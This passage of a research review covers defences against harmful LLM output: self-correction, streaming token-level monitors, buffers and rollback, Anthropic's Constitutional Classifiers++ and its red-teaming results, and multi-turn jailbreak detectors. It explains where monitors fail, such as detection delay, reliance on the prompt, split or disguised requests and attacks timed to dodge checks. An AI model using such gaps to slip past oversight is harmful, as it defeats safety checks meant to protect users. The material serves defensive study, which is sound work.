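The models recovered less often after longer stretches of unsafe reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reached a safe answer in 74.8% of cases after 50 tokens of its own unsafe reasoning, but in only 39.7% after the complete reasoning. Qwen3-8B's rate fell much less, from 87.7% to 81.1%.

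Harm that is hard to recognise was a bigger problem. On prompts that disguise a harmful purpose within innocent-looking reasoning, the two DeepSeek models answered safely only 23.5% and 37% of the time, up from 0% before this training. The classifier used in training may be part of the reason. In a check of 2,935 pieces of reasoning, it missed about a third of the unsafe ones, and failures it misses are not stored for the model to practise on.

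Both *Self-ReSET* and Mao and colleagues used standard jailbreak tests, so their results don't show how well the methods would work against an attacker who knows about them.

### Making the model check its answer again

Any-Depth Alignment needs no further training of the model. In a chat, a hidden marker precedes each of the model's answers, and safety training has taught the model to refuse harmful requests at that point. Every 100 tokens, the software copies the unfinished answer, adds the marker to the end of the copy and has the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the answer. Otherwise it discards the copy and the model continues the original answer.

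When 100 tokens of harmful text were prefilled, Claude Sonnet 4 refused to continue in less than 25% of cases. With the repeated marker, it refused in more than 95% of cases, even after 500 tokens. The method works less well on models with weak safety training because it relies on what they learned from that training.

In a second version, a simple classifier reads the model's internal state at the marker and stops the answer if that state indicates harm, without waiting for the model to write a refusal. It stopped nearly all harmful continuations up to 2,500 tokens long and added almost no refusals on harmless tests. It also cut the success rates of several existing jailbreak methods from over 50% to below 3%. A model can therefore keep writing harmful text while its internal state clearly indicates that the text is harmful, which resembles self-jailbreak.

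In *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, Li and Kim (2025) build similar checks into the model itself, which assesses both the request and its own text as it writes. They report less than 20% overhead. Any-Depth Alignment is closer to an outside monitor, because software decides when to check and whether to stop. A fully separate monitor can also roll the model back to an earlier point in its answer.

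### When the model misjudges its own answer

In most of these methods, the model that makes the mistake must also detect it, and the input that led to the mistake is still in its context when it checks the draft. In Zhang, Chi and colleagues' tests, Llama reset in 98.9% of cases after plain prefilling but in only 36.5% under the informed attack.

A separate classifier can check the answer without the attacker's prompt in its input, although it may share some of the model's weaknesses. Self-correction is best suited to failures where the harm is obvious once the text is written, and least suited to subtle ones, such as a reply that gently confirms a delusion, because the model may not detect them.

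### When the user has already read the draft

A reset deletes text from the answer, but the user may have already read it. Because a reset can come at any point, an operator who wants to hide every discarded draft has to hold back the whole answer until it is complete. Users would then lose the word-by-word display they are used to.

Sel and colleagues propose a small buffer that keeps the display slightly behind the model, so the model can delete its last few tokens before the user sees them. If the buffer holds 20 tokens and the model deletes 50, the user has already seen 30 of them. A longer buffer hides more but adds delay.

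Deleting the key step of a dangerous procedure doesn't help if the user has already copied it, but an insult does less damage if the model withdraws it at once. Silent deletion may even be the wrong response for a user with a growing delusion. Someone who suspects hidden messages could find one in a sentence that appears and then vanishes, so an open correction would probably be better.

Correcting the chain of thought avoids the problem if the service hides the reasoning, but not if users can see it.

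### One answer or a whole conversation

Most safety tests of these methods ended after a single answer, so they don't show whether a model that corrects itself in one turn gives a harmful answer in the next, or whether it still corrects itself in the fiftieth.

Backtracking could help in long conversations if earlier unsafe replies make later ones more likely. If the application stores only the corrected answer, the harmful draft stays out of the conversation history. A refusal at the next turn would leave the harmful reply there.

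This training would help less in a multi-turn jailbreak where each reply looks acceptable on its own, because nothing would trigger a correction. A persistent user can also keep trying until a correction fails.

Salmani and Lewis's fifty-one-reply conversations would make a good test. Researchers could run them with two versions of the same model, one with the added training and one without, and record the discarded drafts as well as the final answers. If the final answers stayed safe while harmful drafts became more common, the model would be relying more and more on correcting itself.

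## How quickly can a monitor detect a harmful answer while it is being written?

A separate output monitor can detect harmful text that the model itself fails to detect, but it has to process some of the answer first, and the user may see that part before the monitor flags it. How much harmful text the user sees depends on how soon the service displays each token and on the detection delay, measured here as the number of tokens from the start of the harmful text to the flag.

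### When to check and when to display

The simplest design checks the answer only after it is finished. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the service must then either display an unchecked answer or keep the user waiting until the model has finished.

With a streaming monitor, the user sees only the text that appeared before the software stopped the answer. A short buffer, like the one Sel and colleagues proposed for self-correction, can hide some of that text.

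Amazon Bedrock offers two modes for filtering streamed answers. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the default mode scans each chunk of an answer before sending it, which adds some delay. The other mode sends chunks immediately, scans them in the background and blocks later chunks once it finds a problem. This mode can't mask sensitive information, presumably because the user may already have received it.

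### The streaming content monitor, token by token

A classifier trained on complete answers judges unfinished ones poorly. Li and colleagues trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model on complete answers, then had each model judge an answer again after every new token. The largest wrongly flagged 37% of harmless answers, compared with 7% when it judged only finished ones. Each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm, and partial answers look different from the complete ones in the training data.

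Their streaming content monitor learns from labels on individual tokens instead. It works as follows:

1. After each new token, the monitor processes the user's prompt and the answer so far.
2. It gives the new token a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be harmful in that context.
3. If the score reaches a set threshold, the token counts as harmful.
4. When the number of harmful tokens reaches *k*, the software stops the answer.

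The harmful tokens don't have to be next to each other. If *k* is 3 and the monitor marks the 12th, 15th and 40th tokens, the answer stops at the 40th.

The operator can adjust *k*. When Li and colleagues raised it from 1 to 10, precision (the share of flags that were correct) rose from about 84% to 98%, while recall (the share of harmful answers caught) fell from about 99% to 91%. They suggest a low *k* for a children's service and a higher one for customer support. A higher *k* also lengthens the delay, because the model writes more harmful tokens before the answer stops.

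Because the count of marked tokens never resets, long harmless answers are more likely to be flagged by mistake. A monitor that wrongly marks one harmless token in 200 will mark about five in a 1,000-token answer. This problem may not show up in the researchers' data, because the harmless answers averaged only about 216 words and the harmful ones about 416.

The token labels came from a rough procedure. A language model marked the harmful sentences in each answer, and the researchers then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful. During training, a second scorer judged the complete answer, and the monitor incurred a penalty when that judgement conflicted with the token scores:

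penalty = −log(1 − *w* + *w* × *t*)

Here *w* is the estimated probability that the whole answer is harmful, and *t* is the highest score of any single token. When *w* is 0.9, the penalty drops from 1.66 to 0.09 as *t* rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The monitor therefore learns to mark at least one token in every answer that is harmful overall.

The table compares the designs by macro F1. An F1 score combines precision and recall into one number, and macro F1 averages the scores for harmful and harmless answers.

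| Model size (parameters) | Trained on complete answers, judging the finished answer | Trained on complete answers, judging after every token | Streaming content monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
| 7 billion | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

The streaming content monitor was about as accurate as a classifier run on the complete answer, and it stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens on average. It detected about half of them within the first 10% of tokens and over 80% within the first 30%.

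For a harmful answer of average length in this data, 18% is roughly 75 words. Li and colleagues counted from the start of the answer, so this figure shows where the answer was stopped, not how long after the harm began the monitor detected it. A stop at the 75th word may come long after the harm began or shortly before it would have begun.

### Finding where the harm begins

Measuring detection delay requires a label for the first harmful token. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes how the developers of Qwen3Guard-Stream, a monitor that also scores every token, labeled this token automatically. They cut each unsafe answer after every token and had several models continue it. If at least 85% of the continuations from a token were unsafe or controversial, that token became a candidate for the label.

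That test alone would often place the start of the harm too early, because a model can continue an innocent opening in a harmful way. The developers therefore had another model judge only the text written so far, and they marked the start at the first token that met both conditions.

The monitor flags an answer only after two consecutive tokens look unsafe. It scored about two points lower on average than a version that reads finished answers. But using that version to check unfinished answers takes a lot of computation, because it has to start again from the first token each time. If it checked every 32 tokens, it would process 16,896 tokens for a 1,024-token answer.

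To test the timing, people marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 answers. The monitor's first flag fell within that sentence in about 86% of cases. Detection was harder on 569 examples that included the model's chain of thought, where the monitor detected the harm within 128 tokens only about 67% of the time.

A monitor can also try to predict harm before it appears. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained a monitor called StreamGuard to do this. They sampled 16 continuations of each unfinished answer and had a classifier score how harmful each continuation was. StreamGuard learned to predict the average score, so it can stop an answer that is likely to become harmful before it does.

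They tested the 8-billion-parameter versions of both monitors on the same 813 answers. A stop counted as on time if it came by the end of the sentence people had marked.

| Monitor | On time | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict setting | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

Both monitors missed more harmful answers than they stopped late. A buffer can help when a monitor stops an answer late, but not when it never flags the answer.

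A monitor could also get a perfect score on the timing test by stopping every answer at its first word. All 813 answers were unsafe, and in 91% of them the marked sentence was the first one. StreamGuard doesn't stop every answer, since it flagged only 4.5% of harmless answers on a separate test of risky-sounding material. But the timing test can't show whether a monitor reacted to what the model wrote or to what the user asked.

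### How much the opening reveals

Models usually refuse in their first few words or not at all, so the opening of an answer should reveal a lot about the rest. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the opening reveals, using 41,944 prompt-answer pairs collected by giving about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models. A language model labelled each answer by whether it complied with a malicious request. On a sample of 1,050 pairs, its labels matched two human raters' labels 95% and 93% of the time.

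The source collections labelled about half of the prompts malicious, but only 3.66% of the answers were harmful, and the prompt and answer labels agreed on 50.46% of prompt-answer pairs. Whether a prompt drew a harmful answer also depended on the model. Of the 509 prompts that drew one from at least one model, only 18 did so from all seven. An input filter that blocked every malicious prompt would therefore mostly block requests that the model would have handled safely.

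The 50% figure probably understates how well a prompt predicts a harmful answer. About five in six of the malicious prompts came from collections of prompt injections, which are attempts to override a model's instructions and don't necessarily ask for anything harmful. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt labels don't all mean the same thing.

They next trained five classifiers on complete answers and tested them on the first 10%, 20%, 30% and so on of each answer. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing would score about 0.036 here. Given the first 30% of each answer, the classifiers scored about 85–95% as high as they did on complete answers. For four of the five, most of the improvement came within the first 10%.

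Some of that performance has nothing to do with the answer, as the scores without any of it show.

| Classifier | Prompt only | Prompt and complete answer | Prompt-only score as a share of the full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 | 0.885 | 6% |
| WildGuard | 0.379 | 0.685 | 55% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 | 65% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 | 71% |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 | 72% |

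Four classifiers reached more than half of their final performance from the prompt alone. Llama Guard 3 is the best evidence that the start of an answer is informative, because its score rose from 0.052 with only the prompt to about 0.78 with the first 30% of the answer.

These results don't give a detection delay either. Mishra and colleagues tested fixed portions of finished answers and never ran a monitor that stops an answer while it is being written, so we don't know how much harmful text a user would have seen. The final length of an answer is also unknown while it is being written, so a working monitor can't determine when it has processed 30% of it.

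### Monitors that judge the question

A monitor that reads the prompt along with the answer can rely on the prompt so heavily that it hardly uses the answer. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, found this in their own streaming monitor and traced it to the training data. All but 2.2% of the 144,721 unsafe answers in their first training set were harmful from the first token, so training did little to teach the monitor where harm begins.

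They consider this typical of collections of model answers, and the 91% figure in Kavumba and colleagues' test fits that view. Li and colleagues' data has a related weakness, even though its harmful words are spread fairly evenly through the answers. Nearly 99% of its harmful answers responded to harmful prompts. A classifier that flagged every harmful prompt without reading any answers would be correct about 79% of the time. The streaming content monitor did much better, so it must have used the answers, but it often only had to tell compliance from refusal.

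Lenin and colleagues tested for the shortcut with 332 prompts, each paired with one answer that turned harmful partway through and one that stayed safe. The monitor stopped the harmful answer and left the safe one alone in only 13.9% of pairs. It stopped both answers in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. When it stopped a harmful answer, it typically did so 40 tokens before the harm began.

The monitor never stopped only the safe answer in a pair, which Lenin and colleagues take as a sign that it was judging the prompt. This is weak evidence, since a good monitor wouldn't stop only the safe answer either. The early stops and the many pairs in which it stopped both answers are stronger evidence.

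Besides ordinary false alarms and misses, Lenin and colleagues describe two errors that are specific to streaming:

- **Stopping too early:** the monitor cuts off an answer that would have stayed safe. An answer that begins by listing what a chemical synthesis needs could still become a textbook overview or a refusal.
- **Stopping too late:** the monitor flags a harmful answer after the user has already seen the harm.

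Waiting for more text makes false alarms rarer but late stops more common. Many tests can't detect late stops. For example, when *NExT-Guard* (2026) compares streaming monitors, it counts an answer as unsafe if the monitor triggers at any time, so a flag on the last word scores the same as one on the first.

To correct the shortcut, Lenin and colleagues trained a copy of the monitor on 106,043 more answers. They paired each safe answer with an unsafe one to the same prompt, and about half of the unsafe answers began with safe text. Both answers in a pair had to come from the same model. When an earlier attempt paired answers from different models, the monitor's score on the paired test rose from 13.9% to 88%, but its average on standard benchmarks barely changed. The monitor had probably learned to recognise the models' writing styles.

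The released monitor averages the parameters of the original and the retrained copy.

| Six English benchmarks | Original monitor | Released monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1 | 72.8 | 83.6 |
| Safe answers wrongly flagged | 23.0% | 14.3% |
| Unsafe answers missed | 30.2% | 19.5% |

The released monitor has 0.8 billion parameters and matches the best classifiers in the comparison that judge finished answers, which are five to ten times larger. It still misses about one in five unsafe answers.

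Averaging the parameters also made the monitor worse at catching harm that begins partway through an answer. In an earlier round of the work, the averaged monitor detected 47.6% of such cases, while the retrained copy alone detected 72.6%. The averaged monitor scored higher on the standard benchmarks (81.0 against 76.3), so an operator choosing by benchmark score would have picked the one that missed more late harm.

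### What a buffer hides, and what it costs

Lenin and colleagues recommend a short buffer for the most severe kinds of harm, because even a successful monitor lets through the tokens between the start of the harm and the flag. The number of harmful tokens that the user sees is:

exposure = detection delay − buffer length, or zero if the buffer is longer

Suppose a monitor needs 180 tokens to recognise harm and the buffer holds 100. If the answer is harmful from the start, the monitor flags it at the 180th token, when the buffer holds tokens 81 to 180 and the user has seen the first 80. At 50 tokens a second, the buffer delays the first word by two seconds but doesn't delay the last, since the software can release the remaining text as soon as the model finishes.

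The table shows results for the same monitor on a 1,000-token answer, with harm beginning at one of three points. We assume that a classifier reading the finished answer would detect the harm at once.

| Design | Wait for the first word | Harmful tokens seen if harm begins at the start | After 600 safe tokens | After 900 safe tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display at once, judge the finished answer | none | 1,000 | 400 | 100 |
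| Stream with no buffer | none | 180 | 180 | 100 |
| Stream with a 100-token buffer throughout | 2 seconds | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| Hold back only the first 180 tokens | 3.6 seconds | 0 | 180 | 100 |
| Hold back the whole answer until judged | 20 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mishra and colleagues suggest holding back only the opening of an answer as one safeguard, which works well for harm that begins immediately but doesn't stop harm that begins later. A buffer that runs throughout the answer protects as well at the 600th token as at the first, provided the monitor detects harm as quickly there. The HaloGuard results suggest that it may not, because monitors are trained on few examples of harm that begins late.

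A monitor can also miss harm near the end of an answer. In the last column, the answer ends after 100 harmful tokens, before the monitor has read the 180 it needs. The software then releases the buffer and the user sees everything. Checking the complete answer before releasing the last 100 tokens could catch this harm with little extra delay.

Mishra and colleagues also warn that an attacker who knows when the checks happen could time the harmful part to avoid them. A confident verdict after the first 30% of an answer therefore doesn't justify skipping checks on the rest.

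The monitor's own speed can add to the delay. Lenin and colleagues report that it takes 0.37 milliseconds per token when one processor checks 64 answers at once, but that figure is the time for each step divided by 64. Each step takes 23.7 milliseconds and covers one token from each answer, so the monitor processes about 42 tokens a second in any one answer. A chatbot writing 50 tokens a second would be about 78 tokens ahead of the monitor by the end of a 500-token answer. Lenin and colleagues expect that further optimisation would shorten the steps substantially, at least when the monitor checks one answer at a time.

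### CARE: going back and trying again

A buffer also makes it possible to replace harmful text before the user sees it. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, combined a monitor, a buffer and rollback into a loop:

1. The newest 40 tokens stay in the buffer, and the user sees everything before them.
2. After every 20 new tokens, the monitor judges the prompt together with the whole answer so far, including the hidden part.
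3. If the monitor flags the answer, the software deletes the 40 hidden tokens and returns the model's internal state to where it was before writing them.
4. The model writes 40 replacement tokens, and the monitor checks again. The software allows up to five such attempts.

The internal state here is the key-value cache, which stores the model's calculations for the text so far. Rewinding it makes the model continue as if it had never written the deleted tokens.

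The loop can't rewind text that the user has already seen. If the harm began 60 tokens before the flag, 20 harmful tokens remain on the screen and in the model's context, where they may lead the model to continue in the same way.

The model's next step after the rollback matters more than the rollback itself. Hu and colleagues tested several options for this step on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the most successful one, the software shows the model its flagged answer and prompts it to write a brief self-criticism that starts with an apology. This self-criticism fills the buffer and steers the rest of the answer.

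The quality score in the table is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o judged the answer better than its own. The wait includes the 40 tokens at the start and 40 more for each rollback.

| After a rollback | Harmful answers | Quality | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write again in the normal way | 10.06% | 58.34 | 66 tokens |
| Begin with a set apology | 6.09% | 55.24 | 54 tokens |
| Write a self-criticism | 5.79% | 54.72 | 58 tokens |
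| Write a self-criticism that begins with an apology | 4.53% | 55.95 | 57 tokens |

Without any monitoring, 12.28% of the model's answers were harmful. Rolling back and simply trying again removed less than a fifth of those harmful answers, which supports Zhang, Chi and colleagues' decision to keep discarded drafts in the model's context.

The experiments also show that intervening only after a flag can work better than intervening at every token. One technique steers the model away from words that an uncensored model would choose. Applied at full strength to every token, it cut the share of harmful answers to 6.55% but made the answers so poor that they won almost no comparisons. Used only after a flag, within CARE's loop, it cut the share to 4.57% and kept the quality score at 49.63.

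At 50 tokens a second, an average wait of 57 tokens is a little over a second, not counting the time the monitor takes. Hu and colleagues also compared two ways to use a longer wait. Allowing more attempts with a small buffer lowered the share of harmful answers to about 4.5% but no further. Enlarging the buffer lowered it to about 1%, with an average wait of 120 tokens and some loss of quality. A larger buffer probably helps because the rollback removes more of the text that led to the harm, whereas each new attempt with a small buffer starts from the same place.

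That 1% may come with many false alarms. The largest buffer in the comparison held 60 tokens, so an average wait of 120 tokens implies about one rollback per answer. Without monitoring, only about one answer in eight was harmful.

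## What does a classifier gain from reading the whole conversation?

A fast monitor can still miss harm if it reads too little of the conversation. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a set of test dialogues about images, includes one about a picture of a person at a hiking spot. The user first asks what the person is doing. In one version of the dialogue, the user later asks which part of the rock might fail under weight, and in the other, what safety equipment hikers need there. A question about weak rock could come from a careful hiker or from someone who wants to cause a fall, and a classifier needs the rest of the dialogue to tell which.

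The same problem arises without an attacker. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (Park, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) describes a 14-year-old who died by suicide after becoming deeply attached to a companion chatbot. The boy asked what it would say if he could come home right away, and the chatbot affectionately urged him to. Neither message mentions self-harm, but he had also spoken of leaving this world to be with the chatbot.

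### Context and trend

A classifier can use earlier turns as context for judging the newest answer, as an exchange classifier does. It can also track how the conversation changes from turn to turn, as a conversation-level classifier does.

Suppose a classifier rates the risk of each reply from 0 to 1 and raises a flag at 0.6. In one conversation the replies score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and in another they have the same scores in reverse. Neither conversation triggers a flag, and both have the same average and maximum. Only the order of the scores shows that the first conversation is heading towards a failure and that the model in the second is moving away from one.

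Researchers also disagree about what a conversation-level classifier should detect. According to *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026), a conversation counts as a jailbreak in some datasets if the user attempted one, and in others only if the model complied. A classifier trained on attempts will flag a conversation in which the model refused every time, so an operator can't tell from the flag whether there is anything to recover from. A single label for the whole conversation also can't show whether the model has already recovered.

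Reading earlier messages can make a classifier more accurate. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) compares the same detector with and without the user's earlier messages, counting a conversation as flagged if the detector flagged any turn. Including them cut false alarms from 51% of harmless conversations to 22%, and misses from 6% of harmful ones to 4%. False alarms fell more than misses, presumably because a message that looks suspicious alone often has an innocent explanation a few turns earlier. A 22% false alarm rate is still too high for a public service to block every conversation the detector flags.

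General-purpose guards can get worse with more history. *DeepContext* (2026) gives F1 scores for four models on 1,010 test cases:

| Guard | Whole conversation | Last five messages |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

The paper's explanation is that the harmless part of a long conversation dilutes the signs of an attack. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why one detector benefited and these four did not, but a longer input alone is clearly not enough.

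### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what the model may help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making the most dangerous chemicals. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but added 23.7% to computing costs.

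That version had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Attackers exploited this separation by spreading a harmful request over pieces that looked harmless, or by getting the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74% to 49% with one such disguise and to 32% with another. This variation suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces the model's performance less.

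*Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) describes how Anthropic closed this gap and then reduced the compute needed to do so. Anthropic replaced the two separate classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which checks the user's prompt first, then reads the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it, together with the conversation that led to it. Like any monitor that works during generation, it still has a detection delay. It also used 50% more compute than the pair it replaced.

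To reduce compute, Anthropic built a cascade. A lightweight classifier read every exchange and passed about 10% of the traffic to a better one, which made the final decision. The first classifier could raise many false alarms because its flags led only to a second check. The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, although a newer, more efficient version of the second classifier accounted for a threefold reduction by itself.

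The first classifier accounted for most of the remaining compute. Suppose it uses 1 unit per exchange and the better classifier uses 3. If 10 of every 100 exchanges go on to the better classifier, the first check uses 100 units and the second uses 30. The first check is then 77% of the total, so the best way to save more is to reduce the compute it uses.

Anthropic did so with a linear probe. It takes the numbers that the model computes internally for each token, called activations, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results:

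score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*

A probe uses activations the model has already computed, so it adds very little computation. For a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The raw score, or logit, can jump at a single odd token. The researchers therefore trained the probe on the average over 16 tokens, a method they call logit smoothing. If one token scores 8 and the 15 others score −4, the average is −3.25, and the probe treats the passage as harmless. In use, the software keeps a running average instead, because a running average requires storing only one number.

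Training is also difficult because the labels apply to whole exchanges, while the probe must score every token. Two answers may share a harmless opening before one turns harmful, and ordinary training would teach the probe that the opening is 50% likely to be harmful. The researchers instead weighted each token in proportion to e raised to its smoothed score. A token that scores 2 then counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −4, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless without a penalty.

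In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The combination did better than either part alone on a collection of about 7,000 past jailbreak attempts.

| System | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | Share of real queries flagged |
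|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system costs about 40 times less than the exchange classifier and 29 times less than the separate classifiers. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025, it flagged 0.05% of queries.

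Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original 2025 system, which refused 0.38%. Most of the drop probably came from something other than the new design, such as different thresholds or traffic, because Anthropic's rebuilt version of the older design flagged only 0.073% and both intermediate systems flagged less than the final one.

### How strong is the red-teaming evidence?

Anthropic tested each system by paying outsiders to attack it, with a top prize of $25,000 to $35,000. The attackers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic counted it as a high-risk failure if a single attack got answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

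The counts are small, so the failure rates are uncertain. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval implied by each count, assuming that failures are independent.

| System | High-risk failures | Failures per million queries | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 in 695,000 | 18.7 | 10–32 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 | 1–32 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 3–21 |
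| Cascade with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28 |

Anthropic reports that the exchange classifier more than halved the rate of successful attacks, but the ranges overlap almost completely. If the two systems were equally easy to break, luck alone would produce a difference at least this large in the exchange classifier's favour about one time in four. The final system's single failure is also inconclusive, since the corresponding probability is about one in seven.

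The evidence is stronger when the three newer systems are pooled. Together they had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, and a gap that large would occur by chance only about one time in 22. All three read the output together with the input, so reading the exchange probably helps, but these data aren't enough to rank the three.

The conditions also changed between tests. For the two later systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old questions and their marking schemes, and shifted the rewards towards attacks that worked on more questions. It also counted queries only from participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, so the query count depends partly on how strict each classifier was.

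Participants in the prize programme probably missed some weaknesses too. None of them found an attack on the two-stage cascade that got detailed enough answers to all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort. Participants also found no universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of attempts, but it may still have one, as the cascade did.

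### TRACE: assessing the conversation before each answer

An exchange classifier judges the current answer, even when it reads earlier turns to do so. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a chatbot to assess where the whole conversation is heading before it writes each answer. The user doesn't see the assessment, which works as follows:

1. The model lists signs of manipulation, choosing from 11 types, such as a gradual narrowing towards a harmful subject.
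2. It makes the best case that the user means no harm and the best case that the user is attempting a jailbreak, and scores each from 1 to 10.
3. It rates the conversation's risk from 1 to 5.
4. It answers fully at a rating of 1 or 2, keeps to general information at 3, and declines at 4 or 5.

TRACE's instructions tell the model to consider whether its own earlier replies have moved towards harm, even if the newest message looks harmless. This makes TRACE relevant to recovery as well as prevention, because it prompts a model that has made concessions to notice them.

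The training data contained 4,000 attack conversations, 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 that were sensitive but harmless. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was first fine-tuned to imitate assessments written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, then trained with reinforcement learning. The reward penalised rating the risk one point too low twice as heavily as rating it one point too high. To discourage needless refusals, it penalised declining a harmless request as heavily as answering it with harmful content.

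Miah and colleagues tested the result with seven automated multi-turn attack methods and 120 harmful aims. They also measured how often the model fully answered harmless prompts that look risky.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Full answers to harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, reading the whole conversation | 55.1% | 90.3% |
| STAIR, which reasons about safety but trained on single prompts | 31.4% | 53.1% |
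| TRACE | 14.5% | 93.3% |

Llama Guard had instructions to look for a harmful trend, and the software replaced any reply it flagged with a refusal, but this lowered the attack success rate by only about a quarter. STAIR blocked more attacks but withheld a full answer from nearly half of the harmless prompts. TRACE blocked the most attacks without withholding so many answers to harmless prompts.

TRACE also worked against two attack methods it had not been trained on, cutting their success rates from 81% to 20% and from 48% to 19%. The same training reduced the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B from 77.0% to 13.8%.

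The model found at least one sign of manipulation in 4% of the attacks' first turns and 85% of their seventh turns, but almost never in harmless conversations. It answered 97% of first turns fully and declined 76% of seventh turns. A single-message filter would have had little to detect in most of the first turns.

The harmless prompts in the table were single messages, however, so the 93.3% is weak evidence about long, sensitive conversations, such as a nurse's questions about overdoses. The attacks also weren't designed to defeat TRACE, and Miah and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew the list of signs could try to avoid them. Because the tests measured whether an attack ever succeeded, they don't show how often TRACE returns to safe replies after failing.

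The assessment would also delay the first word of every answer by about five seconds at 50 tokens a second, since it averaged 251 tokens in ordinary conversations.

### PsychoPass: the shape of an attack

*PSYCHOPASS* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) looks for warning signs in the path a conversation takes. Each message is converted into a point in a mathematical space where similar messages lie close together, so the conversation forms a path. Software can then measure how long the path is, how directly it moves and whether it doubles back.

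The data came from 7,525 automated attacks on four models, all using one strategy and lasting at most eight turns. About 70% succeeded. Ozmen and Majumdar tested how well a simple classifier could separate the successes from the failures using the path alone. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a random successful attack a higher score than a random failed one. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

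The classifier scored 0.991, but it was in effect only separating short conversations from long ones. Successful attacks ended as soon as they succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, while every failed attack used all eight turns. Removing the turn count from the classifier's inputs did not change the score, because longer conversations also have longer paths.

For a fairer test, the researchers kept the 2,926 conversations that lasted at least six turns and cut each to its first six. The score fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. Under their statistical model, AUROC depends on the distance *d* between the average successful and failed attack, measured in standard deviations:

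AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A score of 0.991 corresponds to a *d* of 3.35, and a score of 0.70 corresponds to a *d* of 0.74. Since (0.74/3.35)² is about 0.05, conversation length accounted for about 95% of the squared distance.

The researchers then removed more turns from the end to see how early a warning could come. They gave Llama Guard 4 the same shortened conversations.

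| Turns read | Path classifier | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Llama Guard's performance fell to chance when the last turns were removed. This is a limited criticism, because Llama Guard is designed to detect harmful content and the early turns of these attacks contain little of it.

The path classifier seems to detect some warning signs before the harm appears, but the signal is too weak to act on. With six turns, it caught about two thirds of the attacks that would succeed, but only about 30% of its flags were correct, compared with 22% if every conversation had been flagged. The classifier learned to predict which attacks would succeed from data with no harmless conversations, so we don't know how often it would flag an ordinary user.

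### GAUGE: emotional escalation without harmful words

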